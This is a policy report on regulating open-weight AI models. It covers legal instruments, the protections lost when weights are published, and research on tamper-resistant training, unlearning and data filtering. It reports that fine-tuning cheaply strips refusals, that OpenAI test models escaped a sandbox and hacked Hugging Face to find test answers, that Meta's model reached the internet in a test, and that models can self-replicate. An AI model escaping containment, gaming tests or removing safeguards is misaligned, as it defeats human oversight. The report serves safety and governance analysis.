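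Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. It does not approve models in advance. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. If it acted before the weights were uploaded, it could keep a dangerous model from being published in Europe. After the upload, a recall could affect only the developer's own pages and companies that sell access in Europe.

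Someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it under the Act. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The rule could cover a company that retrains a model extensively, but not a person who only removes its refusals.

### Federal rules and the June 2026 withdrawal

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies were due to comply.

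On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which rejected mandatory licensing. It directs agencies to create a voluntary programme through which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies use a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are powerful enough to be included. A model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking might not qualify.

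Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Fable and Mythos that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic could cut off access because it hosted them. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to Lawfare, which described the government's approach as a de facto licensing system.

The government could not have done the same to a published model, because export controls exempt published models and nobody can recall them. On 27 July, less than four weeks after Anthropic's models returned, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. ComplexDiscovery reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis placed K3 about three points behind the strongest closed model on its index. American officials had threatened Moonshot with sanctions over claims that it had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denied. But by the end of July,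 they had not restricted open releases.

The review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The government has published little about the programme, so it is hard to confirm the exclusion or learn how officials justify it. MacCarthy considers the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that declines to take part may face export controls. If both points are right, a developer can avoid the review by publishing its weights, a step it cannot reverse.

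MacCarthy uses Meta to show how odd this is. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the programme as MacCarthy describes it, officials would expect to examine the hosted version before release but not the downloadable one.

### The instruments compared

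| Instrument | Does it cover a developer that publishes weights? | What must the developer do first? | Can the government stop the release? | Does it cover people who modify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Write a safety protocol, test the model and add safeguards | Yes, through a court | Only if they use at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spend over $10 million |
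| SB 53, California | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report; large developers also publish a risk framework and test results | No | Probably only if their own training passes the threshold |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations, if the model has a link to New York | The same as SB 53; large developers must also register | Not on safety grounds | The same as SB 53 |
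| EU AI Act | Yes, with fewer duties for open-source models below the systemic-risk limit | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a data summary; above the limit, also test the model and reduce risks | Yes, but developers do not need approval in advance | Usually only if they use over a third of the original computing power |
| US export rule of January 2025 (dropped) | No | Nothing | No | Not if they publish the result |
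| US executive order of June 2026 | Apparently not | Nothing | No | No |

### Why did governments spare open weights?

The rules are lenient in two ways. The EU Act, the export rule and apparently the federal review are more lenient toward open-weight models than toward other models. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act treat open and hosted models alike, but lawmakers removed the ban on dangerous releases for both. All the American rules now resemble what a legislature would write to avoid a free-speech lawsuit, though this doesn't show that free speech was the reason for their leniency.

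The best evidence for a speech motive is in the comments NTIA collected in 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) told the agency that courts would probably treat a licence requirement for publishing weights as a prior restraint. It conceded that weights are not code and people cannot read them, but argued that they may be more expressive than encryption software because they reflect so much human language. It also overstated *Junger* by writing that the court had ruled that the encryption rules failed First Amendment review. The court left that question open.

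Even this comment dealt with free speech last, starting on page 33, after long sections on competition, research and how little extra risk open models had been shown to add. The group pointed out, for example, that companies would have to spend an estimated 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. Mozilla made the speech argument in a footnote to its own comment.

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, lists the drawbacks of restrictions: they could slow research, make models harder to inspect, and drive talent and investment abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. The last sentence of the list mentions that some commenters had raised the First Amendment, and a footnote cites Rozenshtein's reply. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the evidence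 and not restrict open weights immediately.

The export rule exempted published weights on the grounds that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks. Concern for free speech may have had some indirect influence, because the export regulations already exempted published software, partly to protect free access to information. But the rule presented the exemption as a judgement about current models that a later administration could revise.

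The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation. Industry then made the same argument in a letter that Nvidia's chief executive shared on 24 July 2026. The letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas." It began with 25 signatories and had more than 250 by September, according to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026). Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run downloaded models.

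MacCarthy thinks this campaign partly explains why the federal review leaves out open weights. The timing fits, since agencies were still working on the programme in late July, but the letter came too late to affect SB 53, the RAISE amendments or the June order.

Recorded objections to the state bills concern cost, scope and practicality. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He did not rely on the First Amendment. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties that were not specific enough. Lapowsky reports that one group opposed to AI regulation had spent more than $300,000 in New York that year, and that a political fund backed by AI investors had attacked the act's sponsor in an advertisement. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affected her decisions.

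California made a more deliberate exception for open source in another field. A 2025 law required operating systems to prompt users for their age during account setup. Volunteer projects objected that many of them have no central accounts and no means of running such a system. Legislators then revised the rule in a bill, AB 1856, to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and share it. Slater describes this as matching legal duties to what a developer can control. The bill concerned ordinary software, not weights, but the same reasoning explains why SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only the developer's own copies.

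The EU's AI Act imposes lighter duties on open-source models, even though the First Amendment does not apply there. Its recitals justify this by the models' value for research, innovation and economic growth. The most powerful models do not get this lighter treatment. American lawmakers could have favored open models for the same economic reasons, without fearing that courts would strike down stricter rules.

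Legislators do not always write down their reasons. SB 1047's supporters were already defending it against First Amendment objections in 2024, so the drafters of SB 53 presumably knew about them a year later. A sponsor who expected a lawsuit might choose reporting requirements over a ban. Speech concerns therefore probably had some influence, but the documents give much more support to economic reasons and to the fear that restrictions would not work while other countries kept publishing weights.

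If that is right, a court ruling that weights are not speech would not by itself lead to new restrictions. The exemptions depend more on estimates of benefits and risks, and those made in 2024 and 2025 came before a model as strong as Kimi K3 was free to download.

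## Which protections against catastrophic misuse end when weights are published?

A company that hosts a model can use several layers of protection, so a dangerous request that gets past one may be stopped by the next. Publishing the weights ends most of the protections that operate while the model is in use and weakens some of the others. This applies to downloaded copies, not to copies that cloud companies host.

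### Protections built in before release

Before release, the developer or an outside auditor can ask the model for dangerous help and measure how much it gives. The results stay valid for unmodified copies, but they are a poor guide to modified versions. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that other people can fine-tune a published model, merge it with other models or connect it to new tools, and nobody has to test the result before using it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team, therefore favours audits in which testers get the weights and fine-tune the model for harm themselves, to learn the worst an attacker could do with it.

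The developer can also build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. These safeguards are still in place when the weights are published, although people can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model.

### Protections that need a host

Hosts usually add filters, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Published filters still prevent some accidents and give honest businesses a starting point for their own.

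A host can also check who its customers are and monitor how they use the model over time. Bengio and colleagues describe how a person can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. A filter that checks one message at a time may let every question through, but a host that reviews the whole account may connect them. The host can then slow the customer's access, close the account or call the police.

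If someone misuses a downloaded copy, the developer has no account to close. The closest substitute is the licence, which is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military uses, but Meta's models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

Hosts do not catch everything either. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into what people asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Most of the questions concerned poisons, and the protections failed to stop ChatGPT from answering at least some of them. Records of the exchanges survived, however, and scientists and defence experts later checked how accurate and helpful the answers were. If people had put the same questions to a model on their own computers, OpenAI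 would have had no records to show the experts.

### Protections for when something goes wrong

SB 53's duty to report incidents works less well once a developer has published its weights, because the developer may not hear of the harm. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this difficulty. The code encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on their models.

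The most important protection a developer gives up by publishing weights is probably the ability to fix or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. That August the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way.

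The comparison shows what a developer loses by publishing weights, but not that the loss has harmed anyone, since nobody has reported a fault in gpt-oss that required a recall. GPT-4o's fault also differs from misuse because it harmed ordinary users. Most of them, unlike would-be attackers, would presumably have installed a corrected version if they had been running the model themselves.

The table shows what happens to each protection when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machine.

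| Protection | Who operates it | Can a law on training or hosting require it? | Does it work on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer, sometimes with outside auditors | Yes, through training rules | The results apply to the original file but not to modified versions |
| Safeguards in the weights | Developer | Yes, through training rules | Yes, until someone removes them |
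| Input and output filters | Host | Yes, though a rule about which answers to block may raise free-speech problems | Only if the user leaves them on |
| Identity checks | Host | Yes | No, though a download site could check people before giving them the file |
| Usage monitoring | Host | Yes | No |
| Account bans | Host | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Developer, or a host if the law covers it | Yes | Only if the developer hears about the incident from someone else |
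| Patches | Developer or host | Yes | Only if the user installs the new version |
| Withdrawal | Developer or host | Yes | No, though deleting the file from websites slows its spread |

A law that regulates only training and hosting can therefore require every protection on the list, but most of them stop working when a user downloads a model instead of using a hosted one.

### Two developers with the same model

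Suppose two large Californian companies, Alder and Birch, have trained identical models and tested them with reassuring results. In March 2027 Alder starts selling access through its own servers. Birch does the same but also publishes the weights, and several cloud companies start offering Birch's model. In June a university team connects the model to a new laboratory-planning program and finds that it can help novices complete a step at which people trying to grow a dangerous virus usually fail. The team tells both companies privately.

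Alder can fix the problem before anyone else hears of it. Within a day it blocks requests of this kind, or takes the model offline if the filter proves unreliable. It then searches its records for customers who have received such help, suspends their accounts and reports the most worrying ones to the police. The search goes back only as far as Alder's records, and the company cannot take back answers people have already read.

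Birch can protect its own hosted service in the same way. It can also delete its download page, ask Hugging Face to do the same and publish a corrected model. The UK AI Security Institute team thinks that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make the old one obsolete sooner. But Birch has no records of what people have done with their downloads, so it cannot look for anyone who already knows about the problem.

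Birch also has to decide how much to tell the public. Honest users need a reason to switch to the new version, but a clear explanation would tell everyone with an old copy what that copy can do. Alder can fix the problem before explaining it.

Regulators have limited power even over Alder. Under SB 53, a dangerous finding that has not yet hurt anyone probably does not count as a critical safety incident, so neither company has to report it. California's Attorney General cannot order either model taken offline for being dangerous. The Commerce Department could try to restrict Alder's model through export controls, as it did with Anthropic's, but not Birch's published weights. The European Commission could ask both companies to withdraw their models, but this would not affect copies of Birch's model already in Europe.

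If officials call Alder and persuade it to act, they can solve most of the problem that afternoon, but a call to Birch achieves much less, however cooperative the company is.

A cloud company's powers depend on what it sells. If it offers Birch's model as a finished service, then like any host, it can add a filter, suspend customers or drop the model. But each company decides for itself whether to act, so a customer who loses access at one can try another. California and New York do not require these companies to act.

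A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it does not normally see which model they run. Checking for Birch's exact file would miss fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Researchers are developing watermarks for weights and ways to infer which model a modified version came from, but Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both with some effort. If the model is small enough to run on a laptop, the user doesn't need a cloud company.

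By the fourth week, Alder has put its model back online with a better filter and limited the most sensitive biology features to laboratories it has vetted. Birch's original file is still circulating, perhaps along with versions that no longer refuse anything. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Officials can now do more good by warning DNA suppliers and public-health agencies than by pressuring Birch.

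Alder would be in Birch's position if someone stole its weights and posted them online, so a law requiring good security prevents some of the same harm as a ban on publication.

### How Concordia AI and Z.AI adapt safety rules for open models

Companies that publish weights need safety rules that do not assume they can act like Alder. Tse and colleagues started from a general framework for advanced models by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. They checked each stage of a model's life for recommended measures that work only while the developer keeps control, and suggested alternatives to those measures.

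For models of intermediate risk, the general framework relies on customer identity checks, limits on what goes into and comes out of the model, and oversight of where people use it. All three need a host, so the open-weight version puts more weight on measures that work without one:

- Before training, developers can filter hazardous material out of the data. This lasts well, because users cannot reactivate something that the model never learned. They can, however, give the model dangerous documents to read while it runs.
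- On the finished model, developers can try to make safeguards hard to remove. Researchers have not yet found a way to do this reliably.
- At release, developers can open access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.
- After release, download sites and hosting companies can take over some of the identity checks and monitoring. But when people modify a model and upload it again, the original restrictions on its use often disappear.

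Tse and colleagues also want developers to classify an open model as dangerous at a lower level of risky capability than a hosted one. Suppose a test scores how much a model helps with growing a virus, from 0 to 100. A company might accept a score of up to 60 for a hosted model, because filters, monitoring and bans will stop some misuse, but only up to 40 for an open model. These numbers are invented, and the framework doesn't specify any.

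They have several reasons for the lower limit. Once the weights are published, anyone from hobbyists to governments can use the model, and the developer cannot choose who gets access. Nobody knows where the model will run or what people will connect it to. Attackers can also fine-tune it, so developers should measure the most dangerous abilities a well-funded group could draw out, not just how the model behaves as released.

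Lowering the limit to 40 could count the same danger twice. If testers have already fine-tuned the model for harm and scored the result, the score includes the effect of removing its safeguards. Only the missing monitoring and bans then justify a lower limit, and a smaller reduction might be enough. The framework leaves this to the developer's overall judgement.

The limit also depends on how well society can withstand an attack. A country where DNA suppliers screen every order can tolerate a more capable model than one where they don't. Publishing weights can improve these defences, because defenders get the model too. However, weights published in a well-prepared country can be downloaded in a badly prepared one, so a developer that considers only its home country will set the limit too high.

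Under the framework, a developer tests its model and then classifies it as green, yellow or red. The developer can publish a green model in full, should restrict access to a yellow one, such as by offering it through an API or limiting downloads to approved users, and should not release a red one. If a model is found to be red after the developer has published it, the framework can offer only measures that others would take, such as download sites and the institutions that would respond to an attack.

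The framework is voluntary, and developers classify their own models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in keeping open releases acceptable, which might make its reassuring conclusions less persuasive. Its support for stricter limits on open models is more credible because those limits would apply to its own products.

### Biological misuse

Growing a dangerous virus takes weeks or months of practical work, and a novice would probably return to the model with many questions. Each question gives the company hosting the model another chance to notice the misuse, but the company loses all of those chances if the novice uses a downloaded copy.

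The attacker still needs physical materials, and publishing weights does not affect the people who supply them. Bengio and colleagues list protections that do not depend on which model an attacker uses. DNA suppliers can screen orders and check who is buying. If an attack happens anyway, health agencies can use early-detection networks, quarantines and stockpiled medicines. Little evidence exists so far on how well such measures would work against an attacker with AI help, and an attacker can avoid screening by ordering from a supplier that does not do it.

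Filtering knowledge out of the training data also suits biology better than most subjects. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole technical field, and several teams have used it to reduce what models know about biological risks. A law on training could require such filtering, which would remain effective better than trained refusals would once the weights are published.

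### Cyberattack

In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work. It can search for weaknesses, write the attack code and try again when it fails, all within minutes, and the attacker doesn't have to buy anything that a supplier could screen. A host can limit how many requests a customer makes and close the account partway through an attack. With a downloaded model, attackers can run as many attempts as their hardware allows.

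Potential victims control most of the remaining protections. They can require a second login step, repair known flaws, divide their networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything, and keep backups offline. Large banks do this more thoroughly than small hospitals, so a law on training or hosting leaves the least-prepared organisations most exposed. The UK AI Security Institute warns that open models' progress gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

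Filtering training data is harder in cybersecurity than in biology, because people who defend computers need to know how attackers break into them. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a developer can remove a model's offensive skills and keep its defensive ones.

Publishing one model can also weaken the protections on models that other companies keep on their own servers. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones, without a host watching them experiment.

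But defenders also benefit from open models, as an incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and reached the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had done it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

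GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, helped contain the intrusion at Hugging Face, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines without sending sensitive records elsewhere. It also avoids the risk that a host's filter will mistake its investigation for an attempt to plan an attack.

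### Loss of control

Misuse involves a person who wants to cause harm. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open release. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting the model does, and promise to add it if such evidence appears.

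The Hugging Face break-in is an example of how the danger can begin inside a company. OpenAI's models were in the company's own test when they hacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, as CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented this, but a rule about secure testing might have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly discusses open weights mainly as a misuse problem, while its section on loss of control concerns developers that use AI to automate their own safety work and oversight.

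On the opposing side, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates the release of an autonomous or catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips can run it, so copies could operate in places that no government watches. If only a small group had the weights, the authorities might still stop further spread. Barnett doubts that even shutting down the internet would be enough once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

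Experiments give this argument some support. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into deliberately vulnerable machines with no real defences and install a working copy of a model there. Some open-weight models copied themselves. Hosted models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model instead. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites other researchers who argue that the ability to copy itself does not make a system dangerous, and that its goals, persistence and access to tools matter much more.

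Barnett and the framework can both be right, because publication may not make a loss of control more likely but would make one much harder to end. The lack of evidence also offers limited reassurance, since developers cannot see what happens to published models, as Tse and colleagues say. Their list of accident risks includes a closely related problem. Many products may rely on the same open model, so a hidden flaw, such as an ability to deceive monitoring systems, could spread to all of them, and nobody could repair every copy.

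Laws on training and hosting therefore cover loss of control better than they cover misuse. They can govern the tests and internal projects where a system is most likely to escape first, and they can require a host to be able to switch its model off. They do not help once a system is running on other people's machines. Barnett considers what governments could do then, such as checking that chips run only approved models, which would require moving even small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Such a rule would raise fewer free-speech problems because it would regulate hardware rather than publication. But Barnett thinks it might be prohibitively difficult, and that it would cost far less never to train the dangerous model.

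## Do safeguards built into the weights survive release?

When someone downloads a model, its trained-in safeguards come with it, but most other protections work only when a host runs the model. Deliberate attempts to remove a model's refusals usually succeed and cost little money. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start is a more lasting safeguard, but researchers have shown this mainly for biology and in models far smaller than today's best.

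### Why a little more training undoes a refusal

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text and picks up facts and skills, including some from virology papers and discussions of hacking. The developer then trains it much more briefly on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. This second stage changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned in pretraining stays in the weights.

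*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and co-authors' 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, which makes those capabilities seem to have changed. A little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back.

Suppose a model refuses every question about growing viruses but answers them in detail after someone trains it on ten more examples. Ten examples are far too few to teach virology, so the model must have learned it during pretraining. If the virology had never been in the weights, an attacker would have to teach the model the whole subject.

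### What removal costs

In one of the best-known early experiments, Qi and co-authors compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service with only ten examples and less than $0.20, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The attack also worked on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. Toh and Jain report that Lermen and co-authors undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights, with under $200 of computing.

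Newer models have not done much better. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far each answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is little use to a criminal. When they ignored this condition, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

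Even with the condition, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights reached 0.86 or more, so size alone gave no protection. These scores show that the models stopped refusing and still gave plausible answers, but not that the answers would work in a laboratory.

The largest models are harder to modify. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But if one such group shares its modified model, others can use it without repeating the work.

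Many people already share models in this way. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models without safeguards by searching Hugging Face for two labels that uploaders commonly use. They searched by name and did not test the models, so some entries may be duplicates or may still refuse harmful requests. The searches also miss private copies. Many people who download these models presumably want something harmless, such as help with a violent novel, but anyone else can download the same files.

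### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi and co-authors also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues saw the same effect, with little loss of general ability.

Suppose a clinic downloads a model and fine-tunes it to summarise patient notes. The clinic does not want to weaken the safeguards, and its notes contain nothing dangerous, but the new version may comply with requests that the original refused. The clinic will probably test only the summaries, so it may never notice. If it shares the model with other clinics, they get the weakened safeguards too.

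A defence could therefore be useful even if a determined attacker can defeat it. If a model still refused harmful requests after ordinary adaptation, honest businesses would not distribute weakened versions by mistake.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

In tamper-resistant training, the developer attacks a copy of its own model before release by fine-tuning it to behave badly. It then measures how the weights change and adjusts the original so that the same change would do less damage.

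A method called PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced, shows how this works. Call the model's weights θ and the change that the rehearsed attack makes to them δ. Let L measure how far the model's answers depart from safe ones. The developer then trains the model to make this sum as small as possible:

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

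The first term measures how safe the model is after the attack, and the second measures how safe it is before. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much each term counts. Rehearsing a long attack takes a lot of computation, so PATCHER reuses the same δ for several rounds of adjustment before calculating a new one.

Most tests of PATCHER used a model with 1.5 billion weights. In one test, an attack made an ordinary safety-trained model comply with 56.0% of harmful requests, while the PATCHER version complied with 18.2%. When the attackers used different training material, PATCHER helped much less, reducing the rate from 76.1% to 71.4%. An older defence called TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases.

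The mathematics also suggests that the rehearsal becomes a less reliable guide to the real attack the longer that attack runs beyond the rehearsed length. A developer has to choose the length of the rehearsal before release, and an attacker can train for longer afterwards.

PATCHER's results come from its designers, and such results often look worse when others check them. Casper and colleagues found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When outside researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred training steps. Each step adjusts the weights once and can use several examples.

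Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered one model's worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. The defences did better against a much weaker attack, and one defence, tuned for that attack, cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore stop a careless or half-hearted attempt, but an attacker with the weights can keep trying.

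### Unlearning

Unlearning goes further than refusal training. The developer tries to erase a finished model's knowledge of a subject, or at least scramble the internal calculations that use it. If this worked fully, the model could not provide that knowledge even after someone removed its refusals.

Unlearning often appears to have removed knowledge from a model until someone fine-tunes it. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

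O'Brien and colleagues found an even simpler way for the knowledge to return. They suppressed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology with a method called circuit breaking, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, and the knowledge quickly came back. The model could hardly have relearned it from text that was not about biological threats, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

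The researchers also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite thousands of biology documents to make them wrong, then added the results to the training data. The false documents slightly slowed later relearning, but often raised the model's score on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the model learned enough about the subject's style from them to guess better.

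Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, made models worse at using dangerous information that a user pasted into the prompt, which leaving out training data does not do. But this advantage also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model first.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model's pretraining data leaves out a subject, fine-tuning has no knowledge of it to uncover, so an attacker has to teach the model that subject. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this idea.

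O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the data. For the others, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

There was too much text for people to read, so the team filtered it automatically in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed without further review. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of all documents.

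The team then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The standard multiple-choice test was too easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not suffer.

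Finally, the researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted, whereas defences added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. The encyclopaedia text that undid circuit breaking also had no effect on the filtered models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added later, though it warns that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

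#### How high is the barrier?

The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, which almost any organised group could afford. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

Good training material is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of about 24,000 biology documents, whose makers spent more than $200,000 on it and its related tests. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar, and that dangerous material would be harder to collect than the harmless substitute they used. Nobody has measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need. A state weapons programme could probably collect enough, but a lone novice, who would benefit most from a helpful model, probably could not.

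#### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues pasted in a scientific paper's abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

This matters less if the model adds little, since a person who can find the right paper could also read it without AI. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than novices, and a model with knowledge of the field may likewise search better than one without it. They know of no study that has tested this in large models.

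Filtering training data also works poorly against bad behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as writing abuse or agreeing to a criminal request. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably prevented either. Even for technical subjects, the results depend heavily on how the developer filters the data. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter training data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

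The filter makes mistakes in both directions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the filter is set to catch 98% of the documents it is meant to remove, only 44% of the documents it flags belong in that group. The other 56% are harmless, and some may be useful to a medical researcher. A looser filter would keep more of them but let more dangerous material through.

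Nobody yet knows how these results carry over to the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models learn more from each document, so the few harmful documents that a filter misses could matter more. Larger models may also infer some dangerous facts from harmless ones.

### Removing a separable part before release

Some researchers are trying to keep the knowledge but store it in a removable part of the model. The developer could then host the complete model for approved laboratories and publish a version without that part.

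Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology in a small model of 254 million weights, which they trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of the network for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only that part, while articles labelled as something else trained the rest with the reserved part switched off. Articles with uncertain labels could change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

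This method handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it. With this method, the reserved part of the model already specialises in biology, so it tends to absorb what the missed article teaches, and the developer removes that knowledge along with the rest. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

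The researchers measured how much biology text it took to restore each model's normal performance on biology. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed 13 million tokens. The model with its reserved part removed needed 92 million, the same as a strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 85 million needed after looser filtering. Removing the part therefore worked about as well as leaving biology out of the training data.

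Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The output of such a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the general-purpose core and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if that component is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. A developer that wants to publish a model without virology sets the virology module's m to 0 and deletes its weights.

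The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering had, and left the others largely intact. One training run could produce five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

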